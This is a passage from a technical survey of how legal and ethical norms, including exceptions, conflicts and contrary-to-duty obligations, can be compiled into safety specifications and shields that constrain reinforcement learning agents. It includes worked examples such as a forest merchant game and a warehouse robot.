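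A second experiment used a simulated lunar lander with a policy that landed safely but not always on the pad. The shield steered the lander towards the pad, which a shield that only prevents crashes would not do. The evidence consists of recordings, without success rates.

For the guarantee to hold, the program must have a correct model of which transitions are possible, though not of their probabilities, and the agent must start in the winning region. The policy must also give every action some probability, which a designer can arrange by adding a little randomness. The program can treat chance events as moves by an opponent, in which case every run fulfils the duty, or as random, in which case runs fulfil it with probability 1.

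Sometimes only the weaker guarantee is available. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to games in which both sides move at the same time. In its example, two robots move around a ring of four cells, and one of them has to enter a green cell alone. Whichever direction it picks, the other robot has a move that stops it. If it picks at random, giving both directions some probability, it will eventually succeed with probability 1. The template therefore requires the robot to keep both moves possible, whereas an ordinary shield would only list the moves it may make.

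Templates for separate duties can often be combined, so a STAR can take on a new duty during a run, such as a promise the robot has just made. This works as long as the robot can fulfil all its duties together from its current state. A wrong model is harder to deal with. If the map shows a route to the vault through a bricked-up door, the missed visits accumulate and the shield pushes the robot towards the door more and more strongly until someone corrects the map.

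## Exceptions, priorities and conflicts between norms

Most norms have exceptions. A city that bans delivery robots from cycle lanes may allow them in when the pavement is closed, unless a cycle race is on. Such norms are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception or a stronger norm overrides them.

LTL has no direct way to express this. Adding a formula to a specification can remove traces from the allowed set but never add any. If the specification contains G ¬lane, "the robot is never in the cycle lane", no further formula about closed pavements will make a trace with *lane* acceptable. Logicians call this property monotonicity, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. An exception, however, has to withdraw a prohibition that followed before.

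### Rules that can be overridden

In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues start from norms written in defeasible deontic logic (DDL), a rule language for legal reasoning that has its own theorem prover, SPINdle. A DDL theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which ranks rules that conflict.

| Ingredient | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | marathon → race | A marathon is always a race |
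| Defeasible rule | cones ⇒ closed | Cones across the pavement normally mean that it is closed |
| Defeater | toppled ⇝ ¬closed | Toppled cones no longer show that the pavement is closed, but they don't show that it is open |
| Superiority | r2 > r1 | If r1 and r2 conflict, r2 wins |

The first two examples are constitutive norms, or "counts as" rules, because they conclude facts. Other rules conclude an obligation O(p) or an explicit permission P(p). The city's rules about cycle lanes make a small theory:

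- c: cones ⇒ closed
- r1: ⇒ O(¬lane)
- r2: closed ⇒ P(lane)
- r3: race ⇒ O(¬lane)
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

Strict rules aside, the logic accepts a conclusion if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule for it. On an ordinary day only r1 applies, so O(¬lane) follows. If there are cones across the pavement, c yields *closed* and r2 applies. No applicable rule for the prohibition is stronger than r2, so O(¬lane) no longer follows, and P(lane) does. If a race is also on, r3 applies and beats r2, so O(¬lane) follows again. Adding one fact removes the prohibition and adding a second restores it, which LTL formulas cannot do.

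*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) describes the rules on one side of a conflict as a team, where one rule can support the conclusion while another defeats the attacking rules. The superiority relation must not contain cycles.

### Compiling a closed list of exceptions

If the list of exceptions is complete, a designer can move them into the conditions of the norm. Neufeld and colleagues give the basic step: an obligation O(p) with an explicit permission of not-p when q becomes the single conditional obligation O(p|¬q). Its compliance specification is G(¬q → p), an ordinary safety formula. For the cycle lane, the exception and the exception to the exception together give

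G((¬closed ∨ race) → ¬lane).

A stronger obligation can override a weaker one in the same way. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard puzzle about table manners: you must not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you must. This compiles to G(¬asparagus → ¬fingers) ∧ G(asparagus → fingers).

The original rules are not a safety property, because whether a trace is lawful depends on r1 and also on which other rules exist and how they rank. Once the whole theory is fixed, it determines whether each combination of labels is allowed. There are finitely many combinations, and never being in a forbidden one is a safety property.

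### Finding the bad states

Neufeld and colleagues automate this step with an algorithm called FindBadStates. Its inputs are the set of labels and a normative system written in DDL. For every possible set Γ of labels, it does the following:

1. It gives Γ to the theorem prover as the facts.
2. It collects every p for which the prover derives O(p).
3. If the prover cannot derive one of these p as a fact, it adds Γ to the list of bad states.

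The output is a conjunction with one formula G ¬(…) for each bad set, where the brackets contain the labels in the set.

The table shows a run on the cycle-lane theory with the labels *lane*, *cones* and *race*. The theory derives *closed* by rule c, so *closed* doesn't need to be a label.

| Labels that are true | Obligation derived | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|
| none | O(¬lane), from r1 | no |
| cones | none | no |
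| race | O(¬lane), from r1 and r3 | no |
| cones, race | O(¬lane), because r3 beats r2 | no |
| lane | O(¬lane), from r1 | yes |
| lane, cones | none | no |
| lane, race | O(¬lane), from r1 and r3 | yes |
| lane, cones, race | O(¬lane), because r3 beats r2 | yes |

The published algorithm needs two small repairs to produce these results, both concerning labels that are missing from a set. In the first row, the prover derives O(¬lane), but it cannot derive ¬lane from an empty set of facts. Taken literally, the algorithm would therefore mark a robot that is nowhere near the cycle lane as a violator. To prevent this, the negation of each missing label has to be added as a fact.

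They also have to appear in the output formula. As published, the bad set {lane} produces G ¬lane, which keeps the robot out of the lane even when the pavement is closed, so the exception is lost. With the missing labels included, the three bad sets give

G ¬(lane ∧ ¬cones ∧ ¬race) ∧ G ¬(lane ∧ ¬cones ∧ race) ∧ G ¬(lane ∧ cones ∧ race).

This is equivalent to G(lane → (cones ∧ ¬race)), which allows the robot in the lane exactly when the city does.

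Neufeld and colleagues prove that the output is a compliance specification for the normative system, provided that the system's norms mention only labels or things that constitutive norms define from labels. If a trace violates a norm at some step, the prover derives an unmet obligation from the labels at that step, so that set of labels is on the list and the trace falsifies the formula. Conversely, a trace that falsifies the formula passes through a set on the list, so it contains a violation. The converse requires the second repair. Without it, a trace can falsify the formula by passing through a lawful set that contains all the labels of a bad one.

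The algorithm examines one step at a time, so an exception that depends on the past needs its own label. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) gives an example from a version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat the orange ghost unless they have already eaten a ghost. The paper's program stores a flag once the player has eaten the first ghost and passes it to every later decision.

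The prover takes time proportional to the size of the theory, but the algorithm calls it once for each set of labels, so each extra label doubles the number of calls. The algorithm has to run only once, before training, and can ignore any label that no norm depends on.

Dinesh and colleagues avoid the loop over label sets in their work on blood bank rules. When one rule refers to another, their program replaces the reference with a test of the second rule's conditions. This automatically produces the merged rule for the hepatitis test and its plasma exception. Compiling 12 sentences of the regulation took 26 seconds. The method requires that each reference can be settled with a single copy of the rule it refers to, which was true of the regulation they studied.

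### Adding actions

Many norms concern an agent's actions, which the labels of a state do not show. Neufeld and colleagues give two examples in which the first algorithm gives the wrong result. If an agent must stop at a red light, the algorithm treats every state with a red light as bad, because the prover cannot derive *stop* from the labels. If the agent must not drink while driving, the algorithm treats no driving state as bad, although drinking in such a state violates the norm.

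A second algorithm, ClassifyActions, corrects the list. It needs each action to be described by the labels that hold before and after it. For every set of labels and every action, it adds the action to the facts and runs the prover again.

- If the set was on the list of bad states and the action fulfils every obligation, the algorithm takes the set off the list and records the action as mandatory there.
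- If the set was not on the list and the action leaves an obligation unmet, the algorithm records the action as prohibited there.

A mandatory action gives a formula G(Γ → (before ∧ X after)), and a prohibited one gives G(Γ → ¬(before ∧ X after)).

The algorithm is too strict when there is more than one way to comply. Suppose a robot at a red light must yield, and both waiting and turning back count as yielding. If the algorithm tries *wait* first, it records waiting as mandatory and takes the state off the list, so it records nothing when it then tries *turn back*. The resulting formula requires the robot to wait and forbids it to turn back. If the algorithm had tried the actions in the other order, the robot would have had to turn back. Joining all the lawful actions with "or" in one formula would solve this.

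### The environmentally friendly merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested both algorithms on a game they had written, in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. Some cells contain trees or rocks, from which the merchant can extract wood or ore. It earns rewards for extracting these materials, for picking them up, and for delivering them to the market. In dangerous cells bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version tested. The merchant may not return to the cell it has just left.

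There are 29 labels, such as *has_wood*, *at_tree* and *north_danger*. A loop over every combination would call the prover more than 500 million times, but the norms depend on only a few of the labels.

The first set of norms requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. However, the merchant has an explicit permission to pick up wood if it is not carrying any. The algorithms turn this into one formula:

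G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected)).

*At_collected* becomes true when the merchant has just picked something up in its current cell. The formula therefore forbids the merchant from picking up wood when it already has some, even though the formula contains no label for "pick up". On the best path that satisfies the formula, the merchant arrives at the market with one piece of wood. It still cuts wood that it is not allowed to take, because the game rewards cutting and no norm forbids it.

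A second version closes this gap. Cutting down a tree now counts as deforestation too, and a new rule permits cutting wherever picking up is permitted. One permission thus depends on another, as in section 3 of the fictional Privacy Act. Alechina and colleagues had to work out the effect of that section by hand, whereas here the prover does it. The output gains the formula

G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood)),

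and the merchant now cuts only one tree.

This formula also forbids some harmless steps. It describes cutting as a change from *at_tree* to *at_wood*, but a merchant carrying wood makes the same change by walking from the tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains loose wood. Neufeld and colleagues point out this problem and note that some actions may have no adequate description as a change of state. The problem arises because the labels leave out actions. The automata in Alshiekh and colleagues' shields read the agent's action at every step, so a formula for such a shield can forbid "extract" directly.

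Neufeld and colleagues did not use a shield in the experiment because the tool for it was still under development. Instead, they selected the best paths by hand from those that satisfied the formulas. For both sets of norms, these paths matched the behaviour of an agent whose actions a theorem prover filtered at every step. This is good evidence that the formulas express the norms on one small map without chance events, but it does not show how an agent learns under such a shield.

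### Exceptions nobody listed

Compilation works only for exceptions that somebody has written down. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, recall an example from Plato's *Republic* in which one ought to return what one has borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, to list all such exceptions in advance.

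A missing exception does more harm in a duty to act than in a prohibition. Suppose the office robot must return a borrowed key within ten steps, but the key's owner has just threatened a colleague. The robot should not return the key. But as the deadline approaches, the shield blocks every action except those that return the key in time, so it forces the robot to give the key to someone who may be dangerous. A prohibition with a missing exception usually still allows the robot to do nothing.

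Defeasible logic doesn't supply missing exceptions either. Until someone writes a rule about dangerous owners, the prover concludes that the robot must return the key. Its advantage is that adding the exception takes only one rule and one priority, with no changes to the old rules. Gupta and colleagues get the same benefit in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for consistent sets of facts. They name each obligation and write separate rules for when it lapses. For example, one rule cancels the duty to return a borrowed car if the car is wrecked, and a programmer can add other grounds for cancelling the duty without rewriting it.

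With a shield, the designer must also rerun the synthesis algorithms and solve a new game. For a small set of norms, this may only require restarting a program, but it becomes a problem when norms change while the agent is operating.

### Norms that change during a run

Olson and colleagues describe a user called Karli, who first forbids an AI assistant from sharing her medical records. After her wedding, she allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Later, she requires it to tell her children about her health. Each new statement conflicts with an earlier one, so the assistant needs a policy for deciding which statement prevails.

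By default, the assistant treats sharing as forbidden. A permission makes an exception to any earlier, broader prohibition. A later prohibition that is at least as broad as the permission cancels it. A prohibition that is narrower than the permission, or only partly overlaps with it, prevails wherever both apply, whichever came first. If Karli forbids the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later allows it to share her medical records, the assistant still may not tell him about the prescriptions. This errs on the side of not sharing, which is sensible for private information.

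The assistant gave the right answer in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered the possible types of conflict. The designers wrote the dialogues and the correct answers themselves, and they tested only one action, revealing a preference. The system also treats "you must share" as "you may share", so a duty never causes it to share anything unasked.

A fixed formula can handle some changes of this kind if the designer knows in advance which statements the user might make. Suppose that *permit* is true when Karli allows the assistant to tell her husband, and *forbid* is true when she issues a prohibition at least as broad. With the past operator "since", the condition for telling him is

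¬forbid since permit.

This condition means that Karli has given permission and has not since issued such a prohibition. Varricchione and colleagues' action masks can enforce conditions like this one. The closed list of labels is again a limitation, because Karli may say something that no label covers.

The other option is to keep the rules and run the prover during operation. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule forbids the centre cell, but a stronger rule permits it when a sign is green. To turn the sign green, the robot must take the cube to a check-in cell. Each decision by the prover took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each action took 12.5 seconds. When the robot could move the cube to the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time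 if the centre was forbidden and 53.5% of the time if it was permitted. The planner relied on a learned model's predictions of where the cube would end up, and these were sometimes wrong.

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule in the middle of each run and reset the sign, which revoked any permission to be in the centre. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre cell at that moment, and in 112 of those it had been there lawfully until the change. The new rule was easy to add, but the system could not prevent violations caused by the change itself.

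A shield can prevent such violations if the game includes the change as a move by the environment, but it may then also block permitted actions. In the cycle-lane formula, G(lane → (cones ∧ ¬race)), the start of a race revokes the robot's permission to use the lane. If the abstraction lets a race start at any step, the shield never lets the robot into the lane, even when the pavement is closed. The robot can use the exception if the abstraction guarantees enough notice, for instance if organisers always announce a race, and workers the removal of the cones, at least as many steps ahead as the robot needs to leave the lane. A legislator who wants a shielded agent to benefit from a permission should therefore also regulate how quickly someone can withdraw it.

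### Conflicts without a priority

Two norms can also conflict when nobody has decided which is stronger. Suppose a robot must sound its horn when a cyclist approaches, and must not sound it at night. If a designer compiles the two norms separately, the specification is

G(cyclist → horn) ∧ G(night → ¬horn).

When a cyclist approaches at night, the robot breaks one of the rules whatever it does. It controls neither the cyclists nor the time of day, so it cannot win the game and no shield exists, even if a cyclist appears at night only once a year.

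If the robot controls one of the triggers, it can avoid the conflict. Suppose the first norm instead requires it to sound its horn when reversing. A shield for both norms then forbids reversing at night, so a robot in a dead end at dusk has to stay there until morning. Neither norm explicitly bans reversing at night, and whoever wrote them may not have wanted to ban it.

With defeasible rules, the result is different. If *cyclist ⇒ O(horn)* and *night ⇒ O(¬horn)* have no priority between them, each blocks the other and the prover derives neither obligation. FindBadStates therefore doesn't mark any state with a cyclist at night as bad, and the algorithm in effect produces

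G((cyclist ∧ ¬night) → horn) ∧ G((night ∧ ¬cyclist) → ¬horn).

Each norm has become an exception to the other. The robot can now win the game, but when a cyclist approaches at night it may either sound its horn or stay silent. An unwinnable game would have alerted the designer to the conflict, but here the designer gets no warning that both norms have lapsed in the case where someone needed to choose between them. If the rules were strict, both obligations would follow, every state with a cyclist at night would be bad, and the game would again be unwinnable.

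When two duties conflict, whether the agent should be free to do either is a legal question as well as a logical one. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, treat it as one of the choices in designing a defeasible logic for legal use. A synthesis program should at least list the cases in which two rules cancelled each other.

Waldner and colleagues define a separate duty for when two rules conflict. A red sign requires the cube to be in the centre cell, but the general rule forbids this, and neither rule is stronger. Their logic then permits both entering the cell and staying out, and a further rule turns that combination into a duty not to move. Stopping is a reasonable response for a robot arm, but it would be a bad one for a robot on a level crossing.

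Some duties conflict only because of the circumstances. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a dilemma in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital in an emergency. "Meet the friend" does not contradict "help the child", so a prover for DDL derives both obligations unless it is also given a rule that they are incompatible. No state fulfils both, so every emergency state is a bad state.

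Hatschka and colleagues resolve the dilemma by giving each norm a priority level in an answer set program. Helping the child is at level 3 and dinner at level 2. The solver minimises violations at the highest level first, then at the next, so it derives the duty to help. To assign the levels, a designer gives the lowest one to the norms that are not more important than any other, removes those norms, and repeats this with the rest. This works for any ranking without cycles. Since Neufeld and colleagues' algorithms can in theory use any defeasible deontic logic that has a prover, a program like this could replace SPINdle in the loop. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) instead starts from the premise that full compliance may be impossible, and encodes exceptions as weights on norms.

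Sometimes neither of two conflicting norms has priority, as when two people need help equally urgently and the robot can help only one. Piazza and Sabatini's logic allows several "extensions", each of which is a largest set of norms that can hold together. Here, one extension contains the duty to help the first person and another contains the duty to help the second. Their logic is credulous, meaning it accepts an obligation if at least one extension contains it. They argue that a more sceptical logic would discard viable obligations too early.

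Piazza and Sabatini do not apply this to shields, but a designer could. If a state counts as bad only when it fails every extension, the compiled rule for this case is

G(both_need_help → (help_first ∨ help_second)).

This is a safety formula, and the robot can satisfy it as long as it can always reach one of the two in time. Compiling the two duties separately would make the game unwinnable, and letting them cancel each other out would permit the robot to help neither.

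## Obligations that arise from a violation

An agent that uses an exception does nothing wrong, but a contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only when someone violates another obligation, called the primary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives two examples: if you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, and if you return library books late, you must pay a fine. Most people neglect a duty now and then, and what they do next still matters.

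Machines can also have obligations that arise from a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order next.

A shield can prevent every violation of a norm only if the agent can always keep that norm, whatever the environment does. When it can't, the designer also needs a rule for what the agent should do after a violation, and such rules are hard to write down.

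### Jones and his neighbours

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the difficulty in 1963 with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features, but Standard Deontic Logic, in which O(p) means that p holds in every acceptable state of the world, cannot preserve both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* compares three translations, all of which write sentence 1 as O(go) and sentence 4 as ¬go.

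| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentences 1 and 2 give O(tell), while 3 and 4 give O(¬tell) |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The middle row matters most for shields. If Jones goes in every acceptable state, then "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is true in all of those states because its condition is never met. "If Jones does not go, he tells them" is true for the same reason, as is any other statement with that condition. The logic therefore can't be used to determine what Jones should do if he stays at home.

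### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a grimmer example in 1984. John Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry derives an absurd conclusion from these premises:

1. Doe kills his mother, and if he kills her he ought to do it gently, so O(gentle).
2. Killing gently is a way of killing, so *gentle → kill* is true in every state.
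3. If Doe kills gently in every acceptable state, he kills in every acceptable state, so O(kill).
4. This contradicts the first premise, O(¬kill).

*Session 2*, a set of university course notes on deontic logic, attributes the problem to step 3, which relies on the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. The notes also suggest that Standard Deontic Logic has too few grades of better and worse. It has only acceptable and unacceptable states, but the example needs three grades, because killing gently is worse than not killing and better than killing violently.

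One early remedy was to rank the states. In Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics, O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best states among those where p holds. The best states of all contain no killing, and in the best states that do contain one, it is gentle, so both of Doe's obligations can be true together. Piazza and Sabatini get a similar result without a ranking by requiring that a derived obligation be consistent with the facts. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it. The duty to review still holds when no facts are assumed.

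### Why one property is not enough

A secondary norm by itself causes a shield no trouble. Suppose the primary norm is O(p|q), so the agent violates it when q is true and p is not. A secondary norm that requires r in that case has the compliance specification

G((q ∧ ¬p) → r).

The specification of an obligation that arises from a violation has the same form as that of any other conditional obligation, so it is a safety property. For Doe's secondary obligation, the formula is G(kill → gentle).

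The instruction "keep the first norm; failing that, keep the second" is hard to express as a safety property because it sorts traces into three grades: those that keep the first norm, those that violate it but keep the second, and those that violate both. A safety property can only sort traces into allowed and forbidden. Allowing the middle grade makes a gentle murder no worse than no murder, while forbidding it makes a gentle murder no better than a violent one.

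A more expressive logic of traces doesn't help with this. In their paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues mention one that expresses compensated violations more naturally than LTL, but its formulas are still either true or false of a trace. Separate formulas for each grade, like those Alechina and colleagues wrote for the fictional Privacy Act, do distinguish the grades, but they don't make an agent prefer one grade to another.

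The words "failing that" raise a further problem, because they refer to what the agent could have done instead. Two robots may produce the same trace through a forbidden area, one because it had no other route and the other because it was in a hurry, and a property must treat them alike.

Numerical weights can express the order. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, each violated norm adds a positive weight to a total, so violating both norms always gives a higher total than violating only the primary one. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, likewise use penalties to capture contrary-to-duty obligations.

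Exceptions compile into safety formulas, but treating the secondary norm as an exception changes the meaning. Hatschka and colleagues explain why, using a rule that a cottage must have no fence, but that any fence there must be white. Under this rule, a white fence is still undesirable, and painting it white is the least the owner can do. If the rule is rewritten as "There may be a fence if it is white", the owner of a white fence has done nothing wrong.

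### Full and weak compliance

Neufeld and colleagues define two standards that a designer could enforce. A trace is fully compliant with a set of norms if it violates none of them. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, the set contains another obligation that applies exactly when q ∧ ¬p holds, and the trace complies with that one. Every fully compliant trace is also weakly compliant. For a single pair of norms, the specifications are:

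- full compliance: G(q → p)
- weak compliance: G((q ∧ ¬p) → r)

Each formula contains only one norm's requirement, p or r. Neufeld and colleagues prove in two propositions that this also holds for larger sets of norms, as long as no other norm conflicts with either norm in the pair.

Their first proposition is that, under full compliance, the secondary norm is redundant, so removing it does not change which traces are allowed. Any trace that complies with the original set also complies with the remaining norms. Conversely, a trace that complies with the remaining norms complies with the primary norm, so q ∧ ¬p never occurs. The secondary norm therefore never comes into force, and the trace cannot violate it.

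G(q → p) implies G((q ∧ ¬p) → r) for every r, so a designer could replace "kill gently" with "kill slowly" without changing which traces the specification allows. This is the same failure as in the middle row of Chisholm's table.

The secondary norm may still matter in practice, because a shield's model of the world can be wrong. Suppose a shield enforces G ¬zone, "the robot never enters the zone", and the robot ends up in the zone because the abstraction left out a possible event. The automaton for the formula is then permanently in its error state, and the shield's list of allowed actions is empty. The robot needs a second-best rule, but the specification contains none. The robot may not have learned one either, since the shield kept it out of the zone throughout its training. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a check that addresses this gap by verifying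 whether the secondary obligation holds from the states that a violation of the primary obligation would lead to.

The second proposition is that the primary norm is redundant under weak compliance. Removing it does not bring any other norm into force, so every weakly compliant trace stays weakly compliant. Conversely, a trace that is weakly compliant with the set without the primary norm must comply with the secondary norm, because no further norm makes up for violating that one. If the primary norm is put back, any violation of it comes with compliance with the secondary norm, so the trace is still weakly compliant.

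This proposition holds only under two conditions, and both exclude realistic cases. One is that no other norm depends on the primary obligation being in force. In the Privacy Act, for example, the ban on collecting medical information applies only while collecting personal information is forbidden, so removing the ban on collecting personal information would also lift the ban on medical information.

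The other condition is that the secondary norm has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. Suppose a robot must stay out of a zone, must sound its horn if it is in the zone, and must file a report if it is in the zone without sounding its horn. A robot that enters silently and files the report is not weakly compliant, because it violated both the prohibition and the horn rule meant to make up for violating the prohibition. If a designer deletes the prohibition, the same trace becomes weakly compliant, because the report makes up for the only remaining violation, the failure to sound the horn.

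For a set of norms that includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, Neufeld and colleagues' algorithms produce the specification for full compliance. To get the weak specification, the designer first deletes the primary norm.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried both standards on the merchant from their forest game. A second set of norms requires the merchant to be a pacifist: it must stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack, but if it is in one, it must negotiate. Handing its goods to the bandits counts as negotiating. The map tests both norms because the merchant cannot avoid one dangerous area and must later choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a dangerous area.

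For full compliance, the algorithms found several bad states, one for each combination of goods the merchant might be carrying in a dangerous area. The resulting formulas are together equivalent to

G ¬at_danger.

Under this specification the merchant can't leave its home area, because leaving would force it into danger sooner or later.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the prohibition and ran the algorithms again. The result is equivalent to

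G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)),

where *empty* means that the merchant has neither wood nor ore. It must have goods when it is in danger and have none one step later. Nothing discourages it from entering, so the best path under this formula leads through both dangerous areas, including the one it could have avoided.

Translating the norm into a formula also accidentally added a restriction. The norm only requires the merchant to negotiate, but the formula, read literally, forbids the merchant to be in danger with nothing to hand over. The merchant would violate it even by standing in the same cell one step after paying, unless *at_danger* becomes false once the bandits have their goods.

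Neufeld and colleagues compared these results with those of a normative supervisor, a filter that uses a theorem prover to decide at each step which actions the merchant may take. The supervisor produced the behaviour they wanted, and it helped that it checks only for immediate violations. It let the merchant leave home even though a violation would follow, and it selects a lesser evil when no lawful action is left. A shield detects in advance that the merchant will have to break the prohibition, so it never lets the merchant set off.

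### A warehouse with a forbidden zone

A smaller game shows exactly which states each specification rules out. A robot has to carry a box from a loading bay to a shelf. On the way it comes to a junction, where it can take a side aisle or cut through a zone in which people are packing. Two norms apply:

- primary: stay out of the zone, O(¬zone);
- secondary: sound the horn while in the zone, O(horn|zone).

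Other robots follow closely behind, so the robot can neither stop nor turn back at the junction. A pallet may block the aisle, and the robot detects it only when it gets there. The horn runs on compressed air, and one filling lasts for one trip through the zone. The robot can refill the horn only in the bay, where it may also wait for any length of time.

The aisle has two cells and the zone has one. With the bay, the junction and the shelf, that makes six positions. The horn is either full or empty, so there are 12 states. Once the robot reaches the shelf, it stays there. The table shows the elimination procedure for safety games applied to these states.

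| Formula | Unsafe from the start | Round 1 removes | Round 2 removes | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬zone | zone, horn full or empty | junction, horn full or empty | none | 8 states |
| G(zone → horn) | none | zone, horn empty | junction, horn empty | 10 states |
| Both | zone, horn full or empty | junction, horn full or empty | none | 8 states |

Under the primary norm, the junction is a losing state because the environment can block the aisle and force the robot into the zone. The bay is a winning state because the robot can wait there. The aisle and the shelf are also winning states, but the robot can reach them only through the junction or the zone. The shield therefore keeps the robot in the bay forever, just as it keeps the merchant at home.

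Under the secondary norm, the robot loses if it is in the zone with an empty horn. It also loses at the junction with an empty horn, because the environment can force it into the zone from there. The shield therefore makes the robot fill its horn before it leaves the bay. This precaution is useful, but the shield still allows both routes at the junction, even when the aisle is clear. The shelf is two moves away through the zone and three through the aisle, so an agent penalised one point per step will learn to drive through the zone every time, sounding its horn.

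Enforcing both norms gives the same region as the primary norm alone, as the first proposition predicts.

None of these shields gives the behaviour that the warehouse presumably wants, which is to fill the horn, take the aisle if it is clear, and otherwise drive through the zone with the horn sounding. A designer can obtain this behaviour with a different safety formula:

G(zone → horn) ∧ G((junction ∧ ¬blocked) → X ¬zone).

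The robot can win from the same ten states as before, and at the junction the shield now blocks the zone whenever the aisle is clear. But the designer has made an exception to the prohibition, so a trip through the zone when the aisle is blocked now counts as lawful and gives nobody a reason to move the pallet. The designer also had to work out from the map where the robot may be forced into the zone, and would need a new formula for a new floor plan.

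It's also debatable whether the robot was forced at all. With the aisle blocked, it has no other way to go from the junction, but it is there only because it left the bay, where it could have waited. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this difference into a deontic logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. One operator means that something is fixed given what the agents have decided to do, and another means that it would be fixed even if they had decided otherwise.

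Philosophers face the same question in the case of gentle murder. That Doe will kill his mother does not seem enough to oblige him to kill her gently, because he can still refrain from killing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common compromise, under which a conditional obligation yields an actual one only if its condition is settled.

For the warehouse, the designer has to decide when the violation counts as settled. Suppose a shield allows only actions that keep the primary norm winnable, and enforces the secondary norm when no such action exists. At the junction this shield works correctly, sending the robot down the aisle when it is clear and through the zone with the horn when it is not. But it would never let the robot leave the bay, because waiting there always keeps the primary norm winnable. To get any boxes delivered, someone has to decide how much risk of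 a violation to allow.

### Compensation and licence

Weak compliance is the right standard for some norms. Governatori calls a contrary-to-duty obligation compensatory if fulfilling it makes the situation legal again, though less ideal than if no violation had occurred. Section 2 of the Privacy Act, under which a company can destroy data it collected illegally, is an example. For such norms, a shield that enforces weak compliance allows only legally acceptable behaviour.

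The obligation to compensate must also arise only from a violation. Governatori points out that the usual template for contrary-to-duty obligations, "p is obligatory; if not p, then r is obligatory", doesn't require a violation. Applied to the Act, the template would require a company to destroy any personal information it collected, even information a court had ordered it to collect and keep. The condition q ∧ ¬p avoids this mistake if q includes every circumstance on which the prohibition depends, here the absence of a court order.

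In other cases, the secondary norm makes a wrong less bad without making it acceptable. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of gentle murder, where the duty to kill gently does not make killing gently permissible. Similarly, a driver who damages a parked car may be legally required to leave a name and address, but doing so doesn't make the damage lawful. Governatori allows for norms that have the form of compensation but do not legally compensate for the violation.

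A formula alone cannot show whether the response to a violation makes up for it. "If you damage a car, leave your name" and "if you keep a library book too long, pay the fine" both become G((q ∧ ¬p) → r) when the response r is immediate, so somebody who understands the norm has to judge. If r makes up for the violation, the shield can enforce weak compliance. If it doesn't, the designer can enforce the primary norm, provided the agent can always keep it, or use a method that ranks violations.

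Even where the law accepts compensation, weak compliance does not capture the preference for not violating the norm at all. Software that illegally collects personal information every day and destroys it unread every night is weakly compliant every day. If the data is useful before it is destroyed, for example as a backup while another system is down, a learning agent may learn to repeat this routine.

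### Paying later

Compensation usually comes some time after the violation. Writing v for the violation q ∧ ¬p, the rule "if you violate the norm, compensate at some time" is

G(v → F r).

A duty to compensate for a violation is not a safety property if it has no deadline. The agent can always still compensate later, so a shield for the formula allows every action. This does more harm than with an ordinary duty, because the designer has also given up the primary prohibition in exchange for compensation that the shield doesn't enforce.

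With a deadline of k steps, the rule becomes a safety property:

G(v → F≤k r).

The order for the medicine cabinet has the tightest deadline of this kind, since the agent must place it at the very next step.

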